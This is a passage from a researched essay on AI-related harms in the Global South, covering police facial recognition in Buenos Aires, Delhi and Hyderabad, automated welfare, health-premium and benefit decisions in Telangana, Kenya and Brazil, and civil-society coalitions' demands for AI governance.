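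This campaign achieved the most of those described here. The system was still off when Amnesty International reported in 2026. But the judges objected to how the city had run it and did not ban facial recognition itself. The University of Oxford summarises the appeal ruling as a suspension until the required safeguards are in place. The city has been slow to put them in place. Its legislature has not set up the oversight commission it was supposed to create, and its ombudsman never filed the required reports, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*.

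The technology has spread despite the ruling. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) describes similar systems advancing in several Argentine provinces. The city bought access to Clearview in November 2025, and it has been adding cameras while refusing to disclose their locations. Amnesty International and local groups had to use Google Street View to map those around the National Congress. With a licence like Clearview's, an officer can search for a person's name without a camera network, using any photograph, including one taken at a protest.

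### Delhi, Hyderabad and the Internet Freedom Foundation

In January 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the police to use facial recognition to find missing children, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). That March the police bought two systems for about $120,000. Tender documents listed two purposes: matching missing people with unidentified people the police had found, and comparing photographs from investigations with criminal records.

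Police then began using the software for more purposes. In 2019 The Indian Express found that they were running it on three sets of photographs, one of which showed "rabble-rousers and miscreants" and came from footage of protests. After the riots in north-east Delhi in 2020, the home minister told parliament that facial recognition had identified 1,922 perpetrators. The Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, found people whom police had arrested solely because of a match, without solid supporting evidence, so the human check had either failed or never happened. One of them, whom it calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in custody.

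By 2026 the police had linked about 25,000 cameras across the city. That summer they used the system at a protest at Jantar Mantar, the city's best-known protest site. In August they told the Supreme Court that in one week they had identified 2,873 people there with criminal records, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each, as Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They called this a proportionate way to keep order and said the system does not build profiles of everyone present or collect the personal information of peaceful protesters who have no criminal record.

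This defence is weaker than it sounds. The software has to measure every face in view to find the people on a list, even if it discards most of the measurements a moment later. The list also includes people the police have only accused of serious offences, and someone with a criminal record has as much right to protest as anyone else. The police did not say how many of the 2,873 were wanted, or how many of the matches they had checked.

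The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, has spent years making such details public. In 2020 it began Project Panoptic, a public tracker of facial recognition systems, and its freedom of information requests revealed the 80% threshold. Delhi's police had refused to answer several times before the group appealed. Their answers also showed that they had not assessed the technology's effect on privacy before introducing it.

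The group helped to draft the petition of S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad whom police had photographed in the street. In the case, which reached the Telangana High Court in January 2022, Masood argues that the state has no law authorising facial recognition. The city's police commissioner then had to explain the system in an affidavit. He called it a standalone tool for preventing crime and finding suspects and missing people, according to MediaNama (2023), and denied any link to the city's camera network, as The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* reports. Campaigners suspect that the two are linked, and Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* points to a command centre that can reportedly process data from up to 600,000 cameras at once.

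India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that any restriction of privacy needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and the least intrusive means available. The Home Ministry cites a June 2022 police order as the legal basis for the Delhi system. In August 2026 the court agreed to hear a petition in which a member of parliament calls this a "complete legal vacuum" and asks for a halt to indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until parliament passes a law, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). India passed a data protection law in 2023, which the Internet Freedom Foundation had demanded, but it gives government agencies broad exemptions. So far, the Indian campaigns have won more disclosure about police use of facial recognition than limits on it.

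### Crime and missing children

Governments defend these systems mainly as a way to reduce crime, and some of the crime is serious. According to BusinessLIVE, violence in Kampala was spiralling when the cameras went up. People who are afraid to walk home have good reason to want cameras on their street, and they may care less about privacy at protests they don't plan to attend. Hyderabad's police say the technology has deterred crime and helped them catch criminals, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*.

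Wakabi, a critic of the technology, says there is no compelling evidence that the systems have achieved their stated aims in any of the 11 African countries. This lack of evidence does not show that the cameras have no effect. But governments have spent $2 billion, and they control the crime records that could show whether the cameras reduce crime. They could compare crime in districts that got cameras early with crime in similar districts that got them later. Arrest counts are not a substitute, because they do not show how many of those people the police would have caught without the cameras.

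The case for using facial recognition to find missing children is stronger. Innefu Labs says that its software helped to identify 3,000 missing children in its first four days in Delhi. This is a vendor's claim, but it is more plausible than it may appear, because a much larger share of the people being checked are on the list. Suppose police compare 1,000 children living in shelters with a list of missing children, and 300 of them are on it. With the same error rates as in the street example, the software would find 240 and would probably make no false matches. In practice it would do worse, since children's faces change as they grow. A mistake also does much less harm, because it leads to a phone call to the wrong family rather than to someone being jailed.

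Police can look for missing children in shelter records without pointing a camera at a crowd. The need to find these children therefore justifies searching the records, but it does little to justify scanning everyone at Jantar Mantar.

### When the software works as designed

Better engineering could fix part of what went wrong in these cities. More accurate records might have kept Ibarrola out of jail, and a higher match threshold would spare some innocent people a police stop. These are accidents in the ordinary sense, since the police gain nothing from arresting the wrong man.

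Facial recognition software that never makes a mistake can still do harm, depending on who is on the watchlist. Using it to find murderers benefits the public, but if the police add people they photographed at last year's protest, it will identify every one of them who comes back. In that case, each improvement in accuracy does more harm, and an institute that tested only the software would still give it a perfect score.

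This also differs from the problem of a misaligned model, which pursues aims its operators did not intend. Researchers try to solve that problem by making the system do what its operators want, but a surveillance system used by a repressive government already does what the government wants. The conflict is between the operator and the people being filmed, so the remedy has to limit the operator, through a court order, a law or a supplier's refusal to sell the system.

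Segun and colleagues classify police facial recognition as malicious use. The category fits, but the suspected misuser is the government, which also writes the rules on surveillance and runs any safety institute the country may have. In contrast, people who worry about a model helping someone build a biological weapon generally expect governments to help stop the attacker.

Surveillance can cause harm before anyone is arrested. In late 2025 Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, pensioners and activists, about its effects. Some said they went to fewer protests or censored themselves online, and journalists had limited their reporting to protect sources. The interviewees came from groups already involved in protest, and they were also reacting to drones, social media monitoring and force by the police, so the study cannot isolate the effect of facial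 recognition. The city's live facial recognition system had been off for three years, but people who cannot find out what the cameras do are safest assuming the worst.

One can fairly object that this is political repression with better equipment, and that "AI safety" is an odd name for it. Police kept photographs of people they considered troublemakers long before computers could search those photographs. The legal challenges also didn't need a theory of AI safety, since the campaigners won their main victory, in Buenos Aires, under constitutional law, and the Indian petitions rely on a constitutional right to privacy.

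Automation does change the scale of surveillance, though, since no police force could have looked up 7.5 million people by hand. Constitutional cases are also slow. The Buenos Aires system had been running for about a year before anyone sued, and the ruling took two more years. Safety rules in other fields require checks before a product goes into use, and the groups want the same here. Wakabi calls for independent human rights assessments before governments introduce new systems, and Amnesty International wants an outright ban on biometric mass surveillance. After the New Delhi summit, Amnesty complained in *Global/India* that the AI summits had failed to produce the regulation needed for a "digitally safe future".

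A government that wants to watch its opponents has little reason to run such checks honestly. Wakabi therefore also asks the countries that export and finance these systems to impose stricter controls. Those controls wouldn't make much difference in Africa unless China agreed to them, and a buyer that one country turned down could try a supplier in another.

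## Automated decisions about welfare, health cover and identity

In 2016 police in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana, began using software called Samagra Vedika to profile people of interest. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the state tested it that same year on families who buy subsidised food, and that by 2018 it was helping to decide who qualified for most state welfare schemes. A protester filmed by police would rather not be recognised, but a family that needs cheap rice may go without it if the state mistakes them for another family.

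### How a family loses its rice

A family in Telangana must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside, or 200,000 in a city, to qualify for a food card. It also must not own a car or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. No single database holds all this information, so the software searches up to 30 databases and joins the records that seem to belong to the same person.

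Matching records is difficult because the same name can be spelled in different ways. Amnesty International (2024) gives the example of a man whom one clerk records as N Radha Murali Krishna and another as N Radha Muralee Krishna. A program that accepted only exact matches would treat him as two people, so Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution. In general, such a program first discards pairs of records that clearly don't match, then scores the rest on how similar their names, addresses and other details are. As in facial recognition, any pair that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match, so a low threshold can link records that belong to different people.

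After the matching, the software applies simple rules. If a matched record shows a car, it marks the family as ineligible. An official is supposed to check the family's circumstances and may overrule the software, but has to give reasons and evidence.

Bismillah Bee of Hyderabad lost her card in 2016. The state took until 2021 to reject her application for a new one, saying her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller, and the software had confused him with a Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a local non-profit, Bee traced the car's real owner. Officials agreed that the software was wrong, then refused her again because of her income, although it was below the limit.

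Poor records make such mistakes more likely. If a file has no date of birth or phone number, the program can use little besides a name and address. Joining databases can also spread an old error from one office to another. The Reporters' Collective, a group of journalists, found that the government's family database in Haryana, another Indian state, wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions.

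India has tried to avoid guessing people's identities from their names by using Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to biometric data. People collecting rations must pass a biometric check at the shop, but the check may fail, or a clerk may have linked their number to the wrong ration card. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* cites a 2020 report which found that more than 30% of people whose check failed at a ration shop received no rations at all. In 2017 the Right to Food Campaign documented more than 20 deaths from starvation among people who had lost their rations because of Aadhaar problems. This was a campaign group's list, not a controlled study, and other problems may have contributed to the deaths, but a failed check can still deny food to people who need it. Aadhaar also confirms only identity, not eligibility, so several states added programs like Samagra Vedika.

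### A system that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 households, and 300,000 of them are eligible for a benefit. Its system makes the right decision 90% of the time for both eligible and ineligible households.

| Households | System accepts | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 eligible | 270,000 | 30,000 |
| 700,000 not eligible | 70,000 | 630,000 |

The system wrongly excludes 30,000 households and wrongly admits 70,000. If a tenth of the wrongly excluded households appeal and half of those appeals succeed, 1,500 households get the benefit back and 28,500 stay excluded. Even if every appeal succeeded, 27,000 would still be excluded.

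A finance ministry that checked the system's decisions would find that about one in five payments went to a household that did not qualify, and that fewer than one in 20 refusals were wrong. It would probably conclude that the system is too generous, even though a wrong refusal may leave a family hungry while a wrong payment costs the state some money.

Suppose the ministry then tightens the rules, which cuts wrong payments from 70,000 to 35,000 but raises wrong refusals from 30,000 to 60,000. The system now makes 95,000 mistakes instead of 100,000, so its accuracy has risen to 90.5%, even though twice as many eligible families have lost the benefit. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that governments have an incentive to move in this direction because they must find enough fraud to justify the cost of the software.

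### Rechecking Telangana's cancelled cards

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika came into use partway through this period, so it cannot account for all of the cancellations and rejections. S.Q. Masood, the activist who also challenged facial recognition in Hyderabad, went to court for the excluded families. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field verification of every cancelled card.

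About 492,000 families applied for a recheck. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The state had earlier claimed that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors.

The reporters treat 7.5% as the minimum error rate, which is plausible but not certain. The true rate could be lower, because families who ask for a recheck are more likely than others to have a good case, and some may have become poorer since losing their cards. It could also be higher, because many wronged families may never have applied, and officials often sided with the software even when they saw evidence against it. The other 92.5% of rechecks went in the state's favour. The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families in the court petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly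 tagged all three.

### Kenya's formula for health premiums

Kenya's health insurer, the Social Health Authority (SHA), replaced an older fund in October 2024. It charges households 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. More than 80% of workers have no payslip, so SHA estimates income with a proxy means test, which relies on things that are easier to observe. Applicants answer dozens of questions about their home and belongings, such as what their roof and toilet are like and whether they own a radio. A formula weights each answer and adds up the results.

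For *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), Lighthouse Reports rebuilt this formula with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. SHA ignored the journalists' request for information until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to reply. SHA then disclosed the 43 variables and the 2021 survey of 17,000 households it had used to train the model, but not the weights. The journalists calculated weights from 80% of the surveyed households and tested the resulting model on the rest.

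According to Lighthouse Reports, the rebuilt model overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and got only 16% right. It underestimated the means of more than 60% of the wealthiest households. It also placed 39% of households in the poorest two-fifths above that group.

This pattern is normal for a linear regression, which pulls its predictions towards the average. How hard it pulls depends on R², the share of the differences between households that the model can explain. The rebuilt model's R² was 0.66 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones. It predicts the logarithm of consumption per person, a stand-in for income, so for rural households the average relationship is roughly:

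predicted ÷ typical ≈ (actual ÷ typical)^0.46

A household that consumes half as much as a typical one is estimated to consume 0.5^0.46, or about 73%, of the typical amount, which is 45% too high. A household that consumes twice as much is estimated to consume 138%, which is 31% too low. Individual errors can be much larger. An elderly couple in Murang'a County who sometimes skip meals would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because they own a radio and have a covered toilet.

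The government could still decide which errors mattered more. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, says in The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) that the government chose to assess the rich correctly even if this meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned that a rich person whose premium is too low will never report the error, while a poor person whose premium is too high can appeal. The design therefore depends on appeals. When Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant in a poor part of Nairobi, appealed, the automated appeal line rejected her without giving a reason.

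Consultants from IDinsight warned before the launch that the survey was outdated and had very little data from the poorest areas. They called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and proposed changes. When the journalists simulated those changes, the share that the model placed in the right payment band fell from 54% to 47%.

Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, needed an operation on a broken leg. She first had to pay 7,800 shillings, a year's premium at 650 a month. That premium implies that the model estimated her household's income at about 23,600 shillings a month. Her friends raised less than half of the money. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, and she has not been able to afford aftercare.

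Some of the burden comes from the minimum payment, which applies even when the model predicts income correctly. At 2.75%, a household with 6,500 shillings a month would owe 179 shillings, but the minimum raises this to 300, or 4.6% of its income.

SHA replies that the old fund was worse, taking up to 5% of an informal worker's income and as little as 0.17% of a high earner's. It also says it asks 92% of informal households for 850 shillings or less, according to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. This does not show that people are paying the right amount, since Nduta's premium is also below 850 shillings. By SHA's own figures, more than half of informal households face a premium above the old fund's 500 shillings, although joining that fund was voluntary.

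The journalists tested a reconstruction of the system on survey answers, so the live system's error rates may differ. They also did not compare the method with alternatives such as charging everyone the same or funding health care from general taxes. But Khaoya describes the same bias from the inside, so the reconstruction is probably not badly wrong about who overpays.

### Brazil's automatic refusals

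The most detailed evidence from Brazil comes from an audit by its social security institute, INSS. *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026) covers six benefits, including pensions and maternity pay. In the first half of 2025, INSS automatically decided 543,419 claims for these benefits and refused just over half. The auditors examined 261 of the refusals and found that 110, or 42%, rested on answers that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or with official records.

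A representative filled in one claim form for an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form asked about "your" relationship to the dead person and whether "you" had a disability. The representative answered as an adult child without a disability, and the system refused the claim. The auditors observed that people in this position would get a proper assessment only if they gave untrue answers. The system also accepted an answer on another form that a one-year-old was legally emancipated.

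Some of the 110 claimants may not have been entitled to anything, so 42% is not the rate of wrongful refusals. But the auditors show that the system often refused people when it should have asked them another question. The system had 536 active "scenarios" for these benefits, and the institute had no document describing them all.

### Was it AI?

The software varied a good deal from case to case, as did the part it played.

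| Case | How the system decides | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Telangana food cards | Machine learning matches records, then fixed rules apply | False matches that officials accepted |
| Haryana pensions | An algorithm consults a family database | Living people recorded as dead |
| Indian ration shops | A biometric check against an identity number | Failed checks and wrongly linked cards |
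| Kenyan health premiums | A linear regression predicts income | The pull towards the average, an old survey and a choice about whom to overcharge |
| Brazilian benefits | Mostly fixed rules, with machine learning to pick out suitable claims | Confusing questions |

Telangana and Kenya are the only cases in which a model that learned from data did much of the damage, and statisticians used Kenya's method long before anyone spoke of AI. People who reserve "AI safety" for systems that learn could reasonably call the Haryana and Brazilian cases bad administration. Governments made such mistakes with paper files, and better AI might prevent some of them, for example by flagging records that list a one-year-old as emancipated.

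The distinction matters more to lawyers than to the families. A law that covered only machine learning would give Nduta some protection and the Brazilian child none, though both were subject to an automatic decision that ignored their circumstances. A law on automated decisions would cover both, and regulators would not have to argue with vendors about whether a regression counts as AI.

### Fraud, speed and reach

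Governments had real problems to solve. Officials in Telangana used to decide who qualified for welfare by visiting homes. Jayesh Ranjan, who heads the state's IT department, says this was opaque and led to corruption. He also says several departments have checked Samagra Vedika and found it very accurate, but the state has published neither the code nor data to support its claims of large savings. Some fraud is also committed by dealers, and software that screens families cannot stop it. Maher Bee, whom the state refused a card over a car her family did not own, buys the scheme's rice from dealers who siphon it off and sell it at about three times the official price.

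Brazil has better evidence on speed. The institute says it has granted survivors' pensions in as little as 12 hours (Nicolás and Sampaio, *Balancing efficiency and public interest*, 2024). Its waiting list fell from 3.13 million claims in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July (O Popular, *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho*, 2026). Monthly refusals were 66.5% higher than in 2021, but approvals had risen by 72.5%, so refusals alone don't explain the drop. Automation was probably only part of the reason, because the government was also trying to clear the list before an election.

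Automatic refusals may be slightly more accurate than refusals by staff. Brazil's federal audit court found that 13.2% of refusals by staff in 2023 were wrong, compared with 10.94% of automatic refusals in early 2024, the news agency Folhapress reports. The two rates are not directly comparable, because staff tend to get the harder claims and have productivity targets to meet. A further 28.64% of the automatic decisions contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. Still, critics of automation should compare it with the staff decisions it replaces, many of which were also wrong.

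In Kenya, the main argument is about how many people have health cover. By 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million people were registered with the new scheme, up from about eight million under the old fund in 2022. But allAfrica's fact-check, *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), found that the old fund had about 30 million registered members and dependants, though the two schemes count people differently.

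Registering with SHA also does not guarantee cover. SHA had 30.13 million people registered at the end of March 2026 but only 4.78 million active contributors. Contributions also cover dependants, so more people than that have cover, but few informal workers seem to be paying. An earlier count in Radio Generation's *26 million Kenyans registered under SHA as authority reviews fraudulent claims* put the number paying at 890,000, while SHA's March report lists 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector. High premiums are probably one reason. Another may be that healthy people everywhere put off paying for insurance.

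### Which safeguards have worked

Amnesty International wants governments to assess a system's effects on human rights before they introduce it, and to consult the people it will affect. It also wants them to explain the system's criteria and appeals process in languages those people use, and to set up independent oversight. If a government cannot prevent the harm, Amnesty says it should not deploy the system. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *India AI Summit* (2026) also calls for impact assessments, remedies and independent oversight. It criticises the New Delhi summit because exclusion from welfare was marginal or absent in its more than 500 sessions.

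An assessment does little good unless it can stop a launch. Kenya's government received IDinsight's final assessment days before the Social Health Authority opened. IDinsight said it could not guarantee that its changes would improve the model overall, but the authority still opened on schedule.

Outside audits have had mixed results. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test Samagra Vedika. The state had refused to release the code to journalists because the vendor, Posidex, had rights over it. Amnesty's researchers tried to buy access to the general matching program the system is based on, but it cost too much. The journalists in Kenya succeeded because they had an ombudsman willing to act, a survey they could obtain and a formula simple enough to rebuild.

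Their findings have not changed the premiums, though. In July 2026 Ruto abandoned a separate means test for university funding, saying it had nearly closed most universities. A senator asked him to scrap SHA as well, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026), but the government maintained that SHA was expanding access to health care.

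Courts and public auditors have done more. India's Supreme Court got 15,471 applications approved, about one in 13 of those the state processed. Yet Bismillah Bee was still waiting for her ration card in January 2024, and South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that Telangana was using the same software to issue new cards that month.

In Brazil, many people eventually got their money. Of the refused claims in the audit court's sample, 27% succeeded on review, 13% in court and 37% after a new application. These percentages probably cover only wrongly refused claims, since they would otherwise be inconsistent with the court's error rates. The recovery rate is far higher than the 5% in the hypothetical example, but people who may have no other income still wait months for their money.

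When a worker's record contained a doubtful entry, the system ignored the entry and paid a smaller pension without telling the worker. In June 2026 the audit court also ordered the institute to start notifying people about such problems within 180 days, according to JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026). Brazil's auditors have legal powers and access to case files that Amnesty International never had in Telangana.

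Most of these remedies begin only after the harm. Masood's lawyer objected that Telangana had cancelled the cards without hearing the families first, as Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports. The state could have kept supplying rations to each family until an official had visited. Judging by the rechecks, it would have fed about 12 ineligible families for every eligible family that it saved from losing rations. Officials could reasonably call that too expensive to do permanently, but doing it for the few weeks a visit takes would be much easier to defend.

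## What the coalitions demand, and whom they represent

S.Q. Masood's lawsuit over ration cards could help families in only one Indian state, but two coalitions of Southern groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, want rules that would apply everywhere. They published their demands in a joint statement on 3 July 2026, three days before the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva (APC, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

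The statement is mainly about economic power: who owns the computers, who supplies the labour and raw materials, and who keeps the profits. The Alliance also sent the UN its own list of priorities, which deals more with what governments should check before they use an AI system. The two sets of demands overlap but conflict in places, and they depend on different people to act.

### Five demands about economic power

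"Extractivism" is a term from Latin American politics for an economy that exports raw materials and keeps little of their value. The coalitions apply the idea to AI in their full statement, published by CIPESA (2026). They argue that Southern communities supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water, while a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) adds that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. That count is more than a year old and excludes people who run open Chinese models on their own computers.

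The coalitions' first demand is an end to extractivism, which in practice means a global minimum standard for decent work and the use of the precautionary principle. This principle comes from environmental law and allows governments to act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it. A strict version would have prevented Kenya's health insurer from opening days after consultants warned that its formula was unfair to the poor. But delay can also do harm. Brazil's automated system has granted some survivors' pensions within 12 hours, and holding it back could have made bereaved families wait longer. The coalitions do not explain how to weigh the two kinds of harm.

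The second demand, "common but differentiated responsibilities", comes from the 1992 UN climate convention. Under this principle, every country has a duty to deal with the problem, but those that did most to cause it, and have the most money, must do more. For AI, the coalitions want global commitments to fund locally led infrastructure and models in the South. They argue that present rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from South to North. Harm from AI has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide. It is also unclear what China would owe, because the climate convention treated it as a developing country but the coalitions list its companies among those that dominate AI.

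Third, the coalitions want to end corporate impunity. They call for a global moratorium on the sale and use of remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want governments to adopt a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations, which has been under negotiation since 2014. Such a treaty might have spared the Nairobi moderators years of argument over whether they could sue Meta in Kenya. But it would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the United States, where Meta is based, is unlikely to do so. The Dialogue is also the wrong place to seek the weapons moratorium, since its mandate excludes military AI.

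Fourth, the coalitions want international rules on cross-border data flows to recognise "development sovereignty", which would presumably let a government restrict exports of data that its own economy needs. They want communities to have a say in how others reuse non-personal data, such as soil readings or traffic counts, although deciding who may speak for a community is difficult. They also want safeguards for "collective privacy". For example, health records without names can still expose a whole village if they show that many people there have the same disease.

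Finally, the coalitions want public compute, which is publicly funded computing power for AI, open to public-interest users. Their model is CERN, the European physics laboratory funded jointly by its member states. A "CERN for AI" would link research centres through a central hub and give access to researchers from developing countries. The coalitions point out that even open-source models often run on a private company's servers. In its own submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum calls for international public money because private investors avoid risky projects with low returns. It also admits that public financing for development is in crisis, and does not estimate what the network would cost.

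### What the Alliance asks of regulators

The Global South Alliance focuses more on the point where systems affect citizens, and it wants governments to carry out two assessments before deployment. A data protection assessment examines what happens to personal information, and a human rights assessment also covers harms such as losing food or being wrongly arrested. The Alliance also wants independent audits and funding for regional testing centres run by Southern institutions and civil-society groups. These centres could examine systems before governments use them in welfare, health, education, migration or policing. Besides funding, they would need a legal right of access, because a vendor could otherwise shut them out, as happened to Amnesty's researchers in Telangana.

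Developers would have to support their safety claims with their test conditions, known limitations, and failure rates broken down by language, gender and other relevant markers. Separate rates would expose failures in languages such as Swahili that an average can hide. The Alliance also wants transparency about public contracts and data-sharing agreements, usable complaint procedures, and protection against "function creep", as when Delhi's police bought software to find missing children and then used it on protesters.

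| Subject | Joint statement | Alliance's priorities | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | Precautionary principle | Mandatory impact assessments and independent audits | National parliaments and regulators |
| Liability and remedies | Binding UN treaty on corporations | Accessible complaints and remedies | States that ratify the treaty; national governments |
| Prohibited uses | Moratorium on four kinds of system | Moratoriums that include mass surveillance and intimate deepfakes | Governments that buy or export the systems |
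| Data | Development sovereignty and community control | Stronger enforcement of data protection law | Trade negotiators; data protection authorities |
| Money | Infrastructure and public compute in the South | Training, multilingual tests and audit centres | Mainly richer governments |
| Test results | No specific demand | Failure rates for each language and group | Developers, or regulators who can compel them |

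A parliament could pass much of the Alliance's programme on its own. It could require impact assessments and publish contracts next year. The joint statement's demands depend much more on countries that would lose money or power by agreeing to them.

The coalitions do not fall neatly on either side of this split, though. The Alliance signed the joint statement, and the Forum's submission calls for mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems go into use and audits afterwards. The Forum is firmer than the Alliance on voluntary safety commitments, which it rejects because it thinks they have failed.

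### Where the demands conflict

The most serious conflict is over sovereignty. The Forum wants choices about innovation to respect the "full sovereignty of all nations and peoples", and it recommends several texts as models, including a statement on AI by the leaders of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. A government could use the same language to refuse an outside assessment of its police cameras. The Forum clearly does not intend this, since it also wants UN human rights bodies to monitor AI systems after deployment. The phrase "and peoples" could protect an Indigenous community against its own state, but it does not settle who wins when a nation and a people within it disagree, and the state is usually the one that takes part in the negotiations.

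The two programmes also differ in what would count as success. An American company that built a chatbot as safe in Hausa as in English, paid its annotators well and published its failure rates would satisfy most of the Alliance's priorities. Someone who objects to extractivism would still ask why the profits, and the decisions about the next version, stay in California. Conversely, local ownership does not make a system safe. Delhi's police, for example, bought their first facial recognition software from an Indian company.

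In the joint statement, the coalitions call for a new network of public computing centres and for AI to respect planetary limits. These demands can conflict, because a public data centre needs land, water and electricity just as a private one does. Public owners could choose a better site and disclose what the centre uses, but people living nearby might still object.

The Alliance's list would probably help people like Bismillah Bee sooner than the joint statement would, because it would require someone to check the software before it cancelled a ration card like hers. The joint statement better explains why so many governments lack the money and expertise for such checks.

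### Whether to take part

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked civil society, "Should we even engage?" It had three reasons for doubt. The AI summits have mostly been invitation-only, with the second day reserved for closed talks between governments and industry. Voluntary promises can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. Campaigns against AI companies also tend to work best at national or local level, particularly those about data centres, so a summit may draw people away from more useful work.

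The institute nevertheless saw some benefit in attending. The Bletchley summit was about future catastrophes, but it provoked a debate about existing harms. The Paris theme of AI in the public interest gave campaigners a chance to argue for alternatives to the large companies, though the lasting news coverage was of Emmanuel Macron boasting about French firms. AI Now planned a series of conversations alongside the New Delhi summit with the Aapti Institute and The Maybe, in which Joan Kinyua of Kenya's Data Labelers Association was to discuss "human capital", one of the summit's themes.

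Amnesty International was harsher after the summit. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments*, Erika Guevara Rosas called these gatherings "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at securing binding protection for rights. She also said that strong involvement by civil society and affected communities had been absent from the start. Her criticism is fair if the standard is binding rules, since no AI summit has produced any. But that standard is demanding and leaves out smaller gains, such as the developers' promise to test their models in more languages.

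The UN Dialogue has not produced binding rules either, but the coalitions viewed it more favorably. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), the Forum, the Alliance, the Global Digital Rights Coalition, the MAP-AI initiative and the civil-society members of the Gender in Digital Coalition called it a "welcome beginning" and praised the co-chairs. They also complained that women, Indigenous Peoples and other critical voices were underrepresented, and that groups had few chances to speak directly with governments.

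The tone may be warmer partly because they were trying to influence the co-chairs' official summary, and insulting the co-chairs would have made that harder. They also had more to protect at the UN, which already has human rights bodies and treaties that campaigners can use, whereas a summit's host can change the agenda every year.

The Forum and the Alliance seem to have lost some of their demands by taking part. In early July they were demanding common but differentiated responsibilities, a corporate treaty and a "CERN for AI". None of these appears in the thematic recommendations they issued with the other three coalitions at the end of the month. The recommendations keep the precautionary principle and a sentence about community control of data, and most of the rest is about human rights, transparency and remedies, along with a list of prohibited uses. The five coalitions say they based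 the report partly on what they heard in Geneva, so the missing demands may not have come up there. A broader group also usually has to drop demands that some members cannot accept, and MAP-AI works with companies.

In the report, the coalitions ask the UN to tell speakers at least two weeks ahead if a panel's format changes, and to help people from the South get visas. Late changes and visa problems can exclude people even when nobody intends to. Visas may matter even more at the next session, which will be in New York.

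### South Africa's data centres

President Cyril Ramaphosa spent part of November 2026 in Silicon Valley looking for investors. In a speech in San Jose, he said he was determined that Africa should not be left behind, and that South Africa should help to shape AI (Ramaphosa, *South African AI opportunity conference*). The coalitions want that too, but Ramaphosa was also promoting the country's energy, industry, research and access to the African market (SAnews, *South Africa an AI infrastructure investment destination of choice*, 2026). He wanted practical AI initiatives within 90 days of the trip, although South Africa still had no national AI policy (van Rooyen, *Ramaphosa's AI investment pitch in Silicon Valley*, 2026).

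The government published a draft policy earlier in the year, then withdrew it. AI tools had reportedly invented at least six of its 67 citations. Activists writing in Business Report (2026) expected the next version to remove the false citations but keep the same "neoliberal" politics.

While Ramaphosa was in California, unions and community groups held a rival meeting, aiKhona, at the old Women's Jail on Constitution Hill in Johannesburg. The name sounds like *aikona*, a South African expression for "no way". Afterwards they wrote him an open letter, *Dear Mr President, the alternative AI Indaba wants a word* (Daily Maverick, 2026). It includes questions for him to ask the technology companies and others for him to answer himself, on subjects such as decent work and access to water and electricity. They reminded him that organised labour went with his delegation to the United States in May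 2025, when the president of the union federation Cosatu spoke in the Oval Office.

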